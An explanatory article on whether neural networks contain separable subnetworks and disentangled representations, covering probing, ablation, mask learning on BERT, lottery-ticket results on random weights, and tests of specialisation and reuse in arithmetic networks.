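# Disentangled representations in neural network subnetworks: the evidence for modular structure and what it means for interpretability

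## Subnetworks, representations and what it means to separate them

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside it, and because nobody chose them individually, the finished network has no labelled parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, have asked whether it nevertheless has distinct parts. Some look for subnetworks, which are subsets of a network's pieces that can do a job while the rest is switched off. Others look for disentangled representations, which are internal codes that keep different properties of the input separate.

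The main questions are whether trained networks develop separable parts, whether those parts match parts of the world, and whether finding them would make a network easier to understand. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another. For example, a network might split cleanly into parts that correspond to nothing people have a name for. Even if the parts did match the world, finding them would help little if the network's output didn't depend on that match.

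### A network that reads film reviews

Suppose a network reads a film review and outputs whether the reviewer liked the film. *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021) studies two properties of such reviews, sentiment (positive or negative) and genre (drama or horror). Each is a factor, a property that can vary separately from others. Dramas tend to get kinder reviews than horror films, but some horror films get glowing reviews and some dramas get savage ones.

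The network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the numbers through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron with a large positive weight on the signal for "dreadful" and a large negative weight on the signal for "not" would have a high activation for "a dreadful film" and one near zero for "not a dreadful film". Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every review. The activations of one layer, written as a vector, are the network's representation of the review at that layer.

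Most current language models are transformers, which add one complication. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer as a stack of components that read from and write to a shared running vector, the residual stream. At layer ℓ the vector h becomes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

Attention heads mostly move information between word positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and contains neurons of the kind just described. Every component only adds to the stream, so the vector for a position at any layer is the original word vector plus everything added since. This lets researchers examine what a single component contributed.

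A subnetwork of the review reader is a subset of its weights or neurons, run with the rest turned off. A mask specifies the subset with a list that has a 1 for each weight or neuron to keep and a 0 for each one to turn off. The kept weights have the same values as in the original network.

### What the network encodes and what it computes

Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, illustrates disentanglement with videos of a room. Flipping the light switch changes nearly every pixel, so raw pixels are a tangled representation of the scene. In a disentangled representation, one entry would record whether the lights are on, and only that entry would change.

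Disentanglement has no agreed definition beyond the intuition. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposes that a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, should be enough to predict each factor, ideally using only a few of its elements. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) collects three stricter criteria from earlier work, which the review reader can illustrate. Let s be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let g be +1 for drama and −1 for horror. Take a layer of two neurons whose activation function lets negative values through. If one neuron carries s and the other g, the layer meets all three criteria. If a third neuron also carries s, the layer still meets modularity (in a narrower sense than the one used below), because each neuron tracks one factor, but it fails on compactness, because two neurons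 now carry sentiment. If the layer drops g altogether, it fails on explicitness, because the information about genre is lost. Dropping a factor is easy to mistake for disentangling, but *Representation Learning* (2012) distinguishes an invariant feature, which is insensitive to what the task does not need, from a disentangled code, which keeps the factors and separates them.

The definitions above concern what a layer encodes, whereas modularity concerns what the network computes. A module is a part that performs one function and can be removed without much damage to the others. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no universal definition, only the shared idea that a modular thing breaks down into sub-entities. Different fields add other requirements, such as specialisation or reuse elsewhere. Both matter here, and a network can have specialisation without reuse, for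 example if it learns the same operation separately in two places.

The review reader can have a clean code without modules. One neuron in a late layer might carry s and another g, while both draw on the same earlier neurons, which distinguish words about the film from words about the cinema's seats. Damaging those earlier neurons would make both values wrong. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, similarly observe that a network that generates images may offer a separate control for each property of the picture although no part of its architecture is responsible for that property.

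A network can also have separate modules without having neurons that each represent a single factor. For example, one subnetwork could compute sentiment, s, and another genre, g, with nothing shared between them. The next layer could then mix the results, so that its first neuron carries s + g and its second carries s − g. Neither neuron tracks a single factor, but removing the genre subnetwork leaves both carrying s, so the network still represents sentiment.

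Besserve and colleagues also give a formal definition of "module" that allows for the fact that factors in data are often correlated. A group of internal variables is modular if every state it can take can occur together with every state the remaining variables can take. The network must therefore be able to combine positive sentiment with "horror", however rare such reviews are. The definition does not require the two to be statistically independent, which would be unsuitable for correlated factors such as hair and skin colour in photographs.

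### Weights, neurons and subspaces

Subnetworks can be separated most finely at the level of individual weights. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of a mask M on a layer with input h and weights W in two ways. A weight mask gives h · (W ∘ M), where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and a neuron mask gives (h ∘ M) · W. A neuron mask is coarser because silencing a neuron amounts to deleting every weight that leads out of it. With weight masks, one neuron can belong to the sentiment subnetwork through some of its connections and to the genre subnetwork through others. But a layer with n weights has 2^n possible weight masks, and a search over so many may find a subnetwork that performs the task even if training never built one.

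Neurons are the traditional level, borrowed from neuroscience, and they are often the wrong one. Consider the mixed layer again:

| Review | First neuron (s + g) | Second neuron (s − g) | Sum of the two | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, drama | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive, horror | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Negative, drama | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Negative, horror | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

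Neither neuron alone identifies sentiment or genre, but the sum of their activations always gives sentiment and the difference always gives genre. Sentiment and genre lie along different directions in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A set of such directions spans a subspace, which may involve many neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a computation can be modular even if individual neurons are unspecialised, because the modules may be rotated away from the neuron axes.

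In a transformer's MLP layers, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so a factor there may lie along any direction.

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers dispute whether this accounts for what they see in language models. Saha and colleagues distinguish superposition, which describes how features share space, from modularity, which depends on whether someone could disrupt one computation and leave another intact.

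### Probing: what can be read out

Researchers most often test what a layer encodes with a probe. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, they freeze the trained network, record its activations on many inputs, and train a second, usually small, classifier to predict some property from those activations. If a probe can distinguish dramas from horror films using the activations of one layer of the review reader, that layer contains information about genre.

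Probing a subnetwork for information it should not represent is often a useful test of disentanglement. For example, if a subnetwork is supposed to represent only sentiment, the accuracy of a probe trained to predict genre from it measures leakage. With two equally common genres, guessing would achieve 50 per cent accuracy, so a result well above that indicates that genre has leaked in. But if sentiment and genre are correlated in the reviews, a probe could do well by predicting "drama" whenever sentiment is positive, even if the subnetwork contains no separate information about genre. Zhang and colleagues therefore train and test their probe on reviews in which all four combinations of sentiment and genre are equally common.

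A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input, so one baseline is a probe trained on such a network. Another is a control task, in which the experimenter replaces the true labels with random ones that the probe can only memorise. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. If a probe got 88 per cent on the real labels and 80 per cent on the random ones, most of its success would reflect its capacity to memorise. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complicated ones, which may learn to compute the property from whatever the layer contains. But a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, since the network could encode it nonlinearly.

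Another limitation is that someone has to think of the property first. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that this may prevent a complete understanding, because representations can be biased away from features that matter to what a system does, and such features are hard to detect unless one already knows to look for them.

The most important distinction, though, is between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. In the clean version of the review reader, s is in one neuron and g is in the other. If the output is 1 × s + 0 × g, a probe can read genre from the second neuron with perfect accuracy, but changing that neuron's activation can't alter the output because its weight is zero. Real networks may carry similar unused information from earlier processing, and a probe can't identify it as unused because it doesn't measure what later layers do with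 the activations.

One remedy is to remove the information and see what happens. In amnesic probing, a researcher trains a linear probe, takes its direction w, and subtracts from each activation vector h the component along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The network then continues its computation from h̃. If its performance drops, the removed information probably contributed to the task, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. If performance doesn't change, that doesn't establish that the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

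### Ablation: what the network needs

Amnesic probing is a special case of ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its behavior changes. The part can be a weight, a neuron or a subspace, and switching it off can mean replacing its value with zero, the average activation, or the activation from some other input. Using zero may put later layers into a state that no real review would produce, and any damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from losing the part.

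Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity, sufficiency and specificity. A part is necessary for a behaviour to the extent that removing it destroys the behaviour. One measure is 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If accuracy on sentiment falls from 90 to 54 per cent, the score is 1 − 54/90 = 0.4, which is modest even though the network has lost almost all of its accuracy above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sufficiency is tested by keeping the part, disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives, as when running a masked subnetwork. Specificity is how much of the total damage falls on the target behaviour rather than on others. Redundancy mainly affects the necessity score, because a part that contributes to a behaviour can still score near zero if another part takes over when it is removed.

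A component whose removal disrupts only one task may not be specialized for that task. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still boot each of several video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to call any of these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they implement simple operations such as addition, and one game happened to need those particular transistors when the others did not.

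### Double dissociation

Suppose a network reads reviews and identifies their genre and sentiment, and ablating one part of it ruins its performance on genre but not on sentiment. That part may handle genre, or genre may be the harder task and degrade first under any damage. Ruling out the second explanation requires finding another part whose removal ruins performance on sentiment but not on genre.

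That pattern is a double dissociation: removing part A harms only function A, and removing part B harms only function B. It comes from the study of brain injury, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In the mixed layer tabulated above, single neurons fail the test. Setting the first neuron to zero makes both the sum and the difference zero for positive dramas and negative horror films, so the network can no longer classify that half of the reviews by sentiment or genre. Switching off the second neuron does the same for the other half. However, removing the direction that carries the sum affects only sentiment, and removing the direction that carries the difference affects only genre. Whether a network passes can therefore depend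 entirely on whether the test is applied to neurons or to directions.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single ablation, but neuropsychologists have argued for decades about how much it proves. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut built in 1995 to map written words to meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. Cutting those connections impaired performance more on concrete words, while cutting the feed-forward connections impaired it more on abstract words. A researcher following the standard reasoning would infer one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, but the network had neither. The two sets of connections did differ, but they did not divide the work according to the experimenter's categories.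 The same could happen with sentiment and genre.

Chance can also produce this pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that shows apparent double dissociations when it is damaged many times, because some injuries happen to impair one function more and some the other. These cases are the two tails of a bell curve. The objection is stronger against a researcher who picks out striking cases afterwards than against one who fixes the two parts in advance, tests them on fresh data, and compares the results with those of damaging random parts of the same size.

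## Masks that pull separate properties out of a pretrained language model

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 after training it largely to fill in missing words in text. This training did not require it to represent the sentiment of a film review separately from the film's genre. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested whether part of BERT did so anyway, in an early attempt to get disentangled representations out of a language model by switching parts of it off instead of training a new one. Researchers now run similar searches on models more than a hundred times larger.

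### How a mask is learned

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. Zhang and colleagues froze the weights and attached two masks to each of the last six layers, one for each property. A review run through BERT produces one vector with the sentiment mask on and another with the genre mask on. They tried masks over weights and masks over hidden units, or neurons. In both cases, they trained only the masks and, where there were labels to predict, a small classifier on top.

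The training texts come in triplets. One triplet might start with a positive review of a drama, x₀. It also has a positive review of a horror film, x₁, which matches x₀ only in sentiment, and a negative review of a drama, x₂, which matches x₀ only in genre. If z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the vectors that these reviews produce under the sentiment mask, the sentiment half of the triplet loss is

L_sentiment = max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + α, 0).

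The double bars stand for distance, and α is a margin, which Zhang and colleagues set to 2. Suppose x₀ lies 3 units from the positive horror review and 4 units from the negative drama review. The loss is then 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and it reaches zero only when the negative review is at least 2 units further away than the positive one. If the mask lets genre into the vector, the two positive reviews move apart and the loss rises. The genre mask has the mirror-image loss, computed from its own vectors:

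L_genre = max(‖z₀ − z₂‖ − ‖z₀ − z₁‖ + α, 0).

The triplet loss is the average of the two. A second term penalises overlap between the masks:

L_overlap = (1/|L|) Σ_ℓ Σ_ij 1[M_ij(sentiment) + M_ij(genre) > 1].

The bracket counts 1 for each weight that both masks keep, and |L| is the number of masked layers. If the masks share 300 weights in one layer and none in the other five, the penalty is 300/6 = 50. Where the texts have labels, there is also a classification loss, the average over the two properties of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The total is a weighted sum:

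L = λ₁ L_triplet + λ₂ L_overlap + λ₃ L_class.

Gradient descent can't minimise this directly because it makes many small changes, and a mask entry has to be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a continuous score for every entry and set the entry to 1 if its score was at least a threshold τ, and to 0 otherwise. But with a threshold of 0.5, moving a score from 0.70 to 0.71 doesn't change the mask. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to move the score.

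The straight-through estimator gets around this by leaving the threshold out of the slope calculation. The network runs with the real zeros and ones, but the update treats the score as if it were the mask entry m:

score ← score − η · ∂L/∂m,

where η is the step size. For the weight W_ij, which connects neuron i to neuron j, the slope ∂L/∂m is h_i · W_ij · (∂L/∂h′_j), where h_i is the activation of neuron i and h′_j is the total arriving at neuron j. Suppose a score is 0.52, the slope is 0.3 and η is 0.1. The new score is 0.49, and the weight switches off. It can come back, because the slope doesn't depend on whether the weight is currently on. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), who use the same estimator in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, point to this as the reason that a discarded connection can re-enter the subnetwork.

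### Sentiment and genre, toxicity and race

For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose film reviews so that sentiment and genre were strongly correlated in the training set, where 85 per cent of the positive reviews were of dramas and 85 per cent of the negative ones were of horror films. In the test set, each of the four combinations of sentiment and genre made up a quarter of the reviews. A model that had learned to predict sentiment from genre would therefore do worse on the test set.

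They then used a probe to measure how much genre information leaked into the sentiment representation. The reviews for this step were balanced too, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

The second experiment applied the same design to toxicity and race. Models that learn to detect hate speech from human ratings tend to label tweets by Black authors as toxic too often, partly because the ratings are correlated with African American Vernacular English. Zhang and colleagues used tweets whose authors had reported their race as Black or white. They made race and toxicity strongly correlated in the training set and balanced all four combinations in the test set, where chance was again 50 per cent.

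| Method | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Genre leakage (%) | Toxicity accuracy (%) | Race leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without masks or fine-tuning | 82.3 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Neuron masks | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| Weight masks | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |

Fine-tuning continues to train the weights themselves. Adversarial training does too, but penalises the model whenever a second classifier can recover the unwanted property. The weight masks matched or beat both methods on the main task and leaked less of the unwanted property. The difference was largest for race, where fine-tuning raised leakage from 76.8 to 93.0 per cent, presumably because race predicted toxicity so well in the training tweets. The masked models' accuracy on toxic tweets and on harmless tweets also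 differed less between Black and white authors.

The weight masks also separated the two properties when genre was the main task. They classified genre with 87.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.3 per cent for fine-tuning. Sentiment could still be predicted from their representations with 73.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.0 per cent for fine-tuning.

Low leakage is of little practical use if the model still relies on the shortcut, so Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on whichever combination of sentiment and genre each model handled worst. When sentiment and genre were strongly correlated in the training data, the weight masks got 77.0 per cent of that group right, against 69.3 for fine-tuning and 72.0 for adversarial training. When they were uncorrelated, the masks had no advantage, scoring 85.3 per cent against 86.0 for fine-tuning and 87.0 for adversarial training.

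### Syntax and meaning

Syntax and meaning don't divide into two classes the way sentiment and genre do, so Zhang and colleagues built triplets without labels for the third experiment. For a sentence with the same meaning but different syntax, they used a version of the original that had been translated from English into Czech and back. For one with the same syntax but a different meaning, they kept the function words (such as "the" and "of") and replaced each content word with one of BERT's predictions for that position.

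The researchers tested the resulting representations on four tasks. Two depend mostly on meaning: detecting whether a sentence contains a particular word, and rating how similar two sentences are. The other two depend mostly on syntax: predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree, and identifying the tree's top-level constituents. The syntax representations did better than unmasked BERT on the syntactic tasks and considerably worse on the semantic ones. The tasks don't share a single chance level, because they have different numbers of possible answers and similarity is measured by correlation. The researchers call this a very simplified view of syntax and semantics.

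The semantic masks kept more weights in BERT's higher layers, and the syntactic masks kept more in its lower layers, which agrees with earlier probing studies.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how small the subnetworks could be. They fine-tuned BERT on the same combined loss, deleted the 20 to 95 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitudes, and then learned masks starting from the remaining weights. Even at the highest levels of deletion, the semantic representation remained comparatively good on the semantic tasks and poor on the syntactic ones, and the syntactic representation showed the reverse. However, fine-tuning on a loss that rewards separation affected which weights survived, so the sparse version is weaker evidence about what BERT's original training had produced.

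### Finding a subnetwork or building one

The numbers in the table don't establish that the subnetworks already existed in BERT, although Zhang and colleagues describe their method as uncovering existing ones. One reason is that the search was heavily guided. The triplets specify which properties to separate, and in the film and tweet experiments they come from labels for both properties. They also counteract the correlation in the training set. If x₀ is a positive drama review, the other two members are a positive horror review and a negative drama review, which are the two rare combinations. Every possible triplet contains at least one rare combination, so every triplet provides evidence that sentiment and genre can vary separately. The low overlap between the two masks isn't a discovery either, since the overlap penalty rewards it.

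The separation is also incomplete. A probe recovers genre from unmasked BERT with 81.5 per cent accuracy, 31.5 points above chance, and 22 of those points remain under the sentiment mask. The masks remove a much larger share of the information about race, leaving 9.8 of 26.8 points. Masking only the last three layers lowered the probe's accuracy on genre to 73.5 per cent, almost as far as masking six did. That would be expected if sentiment had its own route through the network, but also if the masks simply filtered out some of the genre information in its last layers.

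The most serious problem is that masks can produce a working network from untrained weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, gave networks random weights, froze them, and trained only a mask. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing scores about 10 per cent, the masked random network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy. Rescaling the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, and replacing each with a constant of the same sign, raised this to 98.0 per cent, slightly above the 97.7 per cent for a network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best masked network reached 76.5 per cent, against 78.3 for a trained one. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is a kind of training.

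Ramanujan and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. By keeping 30 per cent of the weights of a large random network, they reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, the same as a smaller network, ResNet-34, whose weights had been trained in the usual way. They also give a counting argument for why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a random network happens to perform well, and S the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them does is roughly

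(1 − q)^S.

If q is one in a billion, the probability that all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) subnetworks of a network with only 40 weights fail is around e^(−1100). The masks over BERT's last six layers choose among tens of millions of weights. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, since they share weights.

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by applying different masks to a single layer of random weights. With pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, the model achieved 98 per cent of a trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92 per cent on another.

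A control for this is to repeat the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, using the same texts, losses and number of training steps. If the masks again reached about 88 per cent on sentiment with 72 per cent leakage, the search alone could explain the result. If they did much worse, BERT's pretraining must have contributed something. Zhang and colleagues report no such control. Their comparison with unmasked BERT shows what is in the representation before the search, but not how much the search could produce without pretraining.

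Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, ran this control for three other properties. They learned neuron masks on pretrained BERT, on a BERT with pretrained word embeddings but random weights everywhere else, and on a BERT with only random weights.

| Task | Pretrained BERT | Only embeddings pretrained | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
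| Parsing sentences | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Masks couldn't turn random weights into a good parser, so the parsing subnetwork in pretrained BERT must depend heavily on pretraining. But part-of-speech labelling keeps most of its accuracy without any trained layers, since a word's identity usually indicates its part of speech. Sentiment and genre may be more like part of speech than parsing, because single words such as "dreadful" or "zombie" reveal so much about them.

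These results make it less likely that Zhang and colleagues' masks built everything from scratch, but they leave two gaps. Cao and colleagues mostly masked whole neurons, whereas the lowest leakage in the film and tweet experiments came from masking individual weights, which allows hundreds of times more choices. They also tested whether a subnetwork could perform its task, but not whether it dropped a competing one. A pretrained network might beat a random one because it offers better material to select from, even if the mask still creates the separation.

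*Break It Down* (2023) closes the second gap for a different set of properties. It describes masks trained on random networks to pick out one of two properties, such as whether a sentence's subject, rather than its verb, is singular or plural. The resulting subnetworks did better on the target property than on the other one, even though there was nothing in the random weights to find. Masks can therefore produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues report, with good performance on one property and poor performance on another, even when the network did not already separate the two.

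Ablation did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. If a subnetwork is a module, removing it should damage the target property and spare the other. In a random image network, removing the subnetwork reduced performance on both properties to chance. In a small random BERT, the rest of the network often still handled the target property and failed on the other, the opposite of what removing a module should do. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their subnetworks alone but didn't test the rest of the network without it.

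Another useful check is to repeat the search and see whether it selects the same weights. *Break It Down* does this for one trained image network, measuring overlap as the number of weights that all the masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Three searches for the subnetwork that detects whether one shape is inside another chose nearly identical weights, with an overlap of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three searches for the subnetwork that handles the number of shapes overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.52, so it would be misleading to call any one result "the" number subnetwork. *Double-Scoring* (2026) also reports that many different effective masks give a network similar behaviour.

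### Later searches in larger models

Later studies have also found masks that isolate particular properties in much larger language models, which supports the 2021 result. There is less support for the stronger interpretation that pretraining gives each property its own subnetwork.

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for weights whose removal would make GPT-2 lose particular facts, such as that a café is a kind of restaurant. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the correct word a lower probability. For facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, removing about 1.4 per cent of the masked weights raised perplexity by 591 on the targeted facts and left it almost unchanged on other facts. Removing the same number of weights at random raised it by 24 on the targeted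 facts and 15 on the others.

That comparison rules out that any damage of this size would have the same effect. It doesn't rule out that the search constructed the effect, because the random masks received no training. With so many weights to choose from, the search might have found a combination of deletions that suppresses the chosen facts even if those weights had not stored them. Neuron masks were also less precise here, raising perplexity on unrelated facts by 22. They also fell short of the best method in *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity from its others. Neuron masks scored 52.2 and 49.8 per cent on its two tests, while the best method, which learns directions in activation space, scored 60.1 and 65.6.

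Some newer subnetworks are very small. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes masks that reduce a language model to predicting each word from the one before it, keeping only about 10 million weights even in models with a billion. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies neurons specific to each of 12 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Each set makes up less than 1 per cent of the model, but related languages such as Slovak and Slovenian share some of their neurons, which suggests that the model is not cleanly divided by language.

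*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that language models contain subnetworks for different personalities. Its method, tested on Llama and Qwen models, selects weights without training a mask. It multiplies the size of each weight by the average activation feeding into it on text typical of a personality, and keeps the highest-scoring weights. This has an advantage over gradient descent, because a fixed formula has much less scope to build a subnetwork that wasn't already there. But in Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed in only about 1 per cent of their entries. Some personalities did not emerge or collapsed into similar ones.

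Ye and colleagues added a step to separate opposite traits further. It assigns each contested weight to only one of the two traits, so the step itself creates part of the separation in that version. They compared their method with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning. These comparisons are useful for someone who wants to control a model's personality, but they don't show whether the personality had its own subnetwork beforehand.

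The best evidence for real separation comes from Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They used the straight-through estimator to train masks over the neurons and attention heads of OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models. Each mask targeted one fact (such as a country's official language) in one format (such as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement). They tested the masks on wordings they had not used to train them. In one OLMo-2 model, switching off the selected neurons and heads reduced performance on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 per cent. The training method barred masks for different formats from sharing neurons or heads, but the masks hardly overlapped even without that rule.

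Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They followed a related model, OLMo-3-7B, through training and looked for cases where it already knew a fact in one format and could handle another format in general. If all formats drew on the same stored fact, the model should have been able to use the fact in the new format too, but it couldn't in 48 per cent of the cases they tested. This supports the view that the separation is real and not created by the mask search.

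However, the model separates facts by how the question is asked, which a person would not have expected. A search for the part that stores the capital of France would find different parts for different question formats. Those parts also don't hold the only copy of the fact. In a Gemma-2 model, removing them reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered immediately, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned step by step first, apparently because it used the parts for other formats while reasoning. It's also unknown how many interchangeable subnetworks exist for a single fact in a single format. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search with the parts already found excluded, to see whether another set works just as well.

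## Tests of whether each subtask has its own subnetwork

Most of the masks described so far select a property of the input, such as sentiment or genre. A related question is whether a network has a separate part for each operation it performs. An engineer designing a calculator would build separate circuits for addition and multiplication, and send every sum to the same adder. Two studies from the early 2020s tested whether trained networks are organised this way, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. More recent work on language models complicates the question further, because it found that two tasks can use the same part for different purposes.

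### Specialisation and reuse

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) proposed two criteria for modularity. A network has specialisation to the extent that it uses different weights for very different functions, and reuse to the extent that it uses the same weights wherever it computes the same function. Reuse makes learning more efficient, because a shared adder learns from every sum in the training data, while two separate adders each learn from only some of them. Reuse should also help with unfamiliar inputs, because a multiplier used for both a × b and (c + d) × e is trained on a wider range of numbers than a × b alone would provide.

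Csordás and colleagues masked individual weights because two functions can share a neuron without sharing any weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask for each function, with a penalty that switched off weights the function didn't need.

They used two measures of overlap. If A and B are the sets of weights that two masks keep, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| (intersection over union)

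IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|) (intersection over minimum).

Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 380, and they have 60 in common. The IoU is 60/420, or 0.14, which makes the subnetworks look almost entirely separate. But the IoMin is 60/100, or 0.6, because most of the smaller subnetwork lies inside the larger one. Large masks also overlap by chance. Two random masks that each keep half of a network's weights have an expected IoU of about 0.33 and an IoMin of about 0.5.

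Since nobody knows how much overlap a well-organised network should have, Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on performance. They tested each subnetwork on both functions, then inverted the mask, deleting the weights it had kept and testing the rest. If the remaining weights can still do function B after the weights for function A are deleted, B doesn't depend on any of the deleted weights. If they can no longer do A, A needed at least some of the deleted weights. But if they fail at both, the result is ambiguous, because losing a few essential shared weights can do as much damage as losing a completely shared subnetwork.

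### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input indicated which operation to perform. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which encourages sharing, so any separation would have to arise in spite of the design. These are the results for a feed-forward network, which passes its input through the layers once:

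| Weights left on | Accuracy on addition (%) | Accuracy on multiplication (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition mask only | 100 | 0 |
| Everything except the addition mask | 13 | 69 |
| Multiplication mask only | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 |

Each subnetwork performed its own operation perfectly and failed at the other. It tended to apply its own operation regardless of the instruction, so the addition subnetwork added even when the input specified multiplication. But the separation was incomplete, because inverting the mask to delete the multiplication weights reduced accuracy on addition to 20 per cent. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, deleting either subnetwork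 left accuracy on both operations at 6 per cent or less.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, this time with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The operation was identical and the numbers came from the same distribution, so a single adder would have been enough. The feed-forward network received one pair at a time, since it couldn't use the same weights for two different sums at once.

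| Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b (%) | Accuracy on c + d (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b only | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for c + d only | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 |

Deleting the weights for one sum barely affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. The separation was even clearer in the LSTM, which scored 99 or 100 per cent on the remaining sum and 2 per cent on the deleted one.

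Some of this separation was inevitable, because the sums had separate inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inverted masks only in the hidden layers, and kept the input and output connections that both sums needed. Without the hidden weights for a + b, the feed-forward network scored 62 per cent on c + d and 7 per cent on a + b, so the sums still relied on largely different hidden weights.

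But when the researchers left the input and output layers completely unmasked, the network scored about 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had deleted. They suggest that the network contained several subnetworks that could do the same sum.

### Why the networks didn't reuse their adder

The method might have been unable to detect sharing. To check, Csordás and colleagues took a trained feed-forward network and replaced the input and output weights for one sum with copies of those for the other. This made the two pairs of numbers indistinguishable to the hidden layers, where the masks then showed almost complete sharing. The result also shows that one adder could have computed both sums, although training hadn't produced that solution.

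Their explanation is that routing information is difficult. To compute c + d with the adder it uses for a + b, a network must deliver c and d in the same form as a and b, then send the answer to a different place. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, so they need a special structure to make numbers from different sources arrive in the same form. Learning a second adder may be easier. Csordás and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike.

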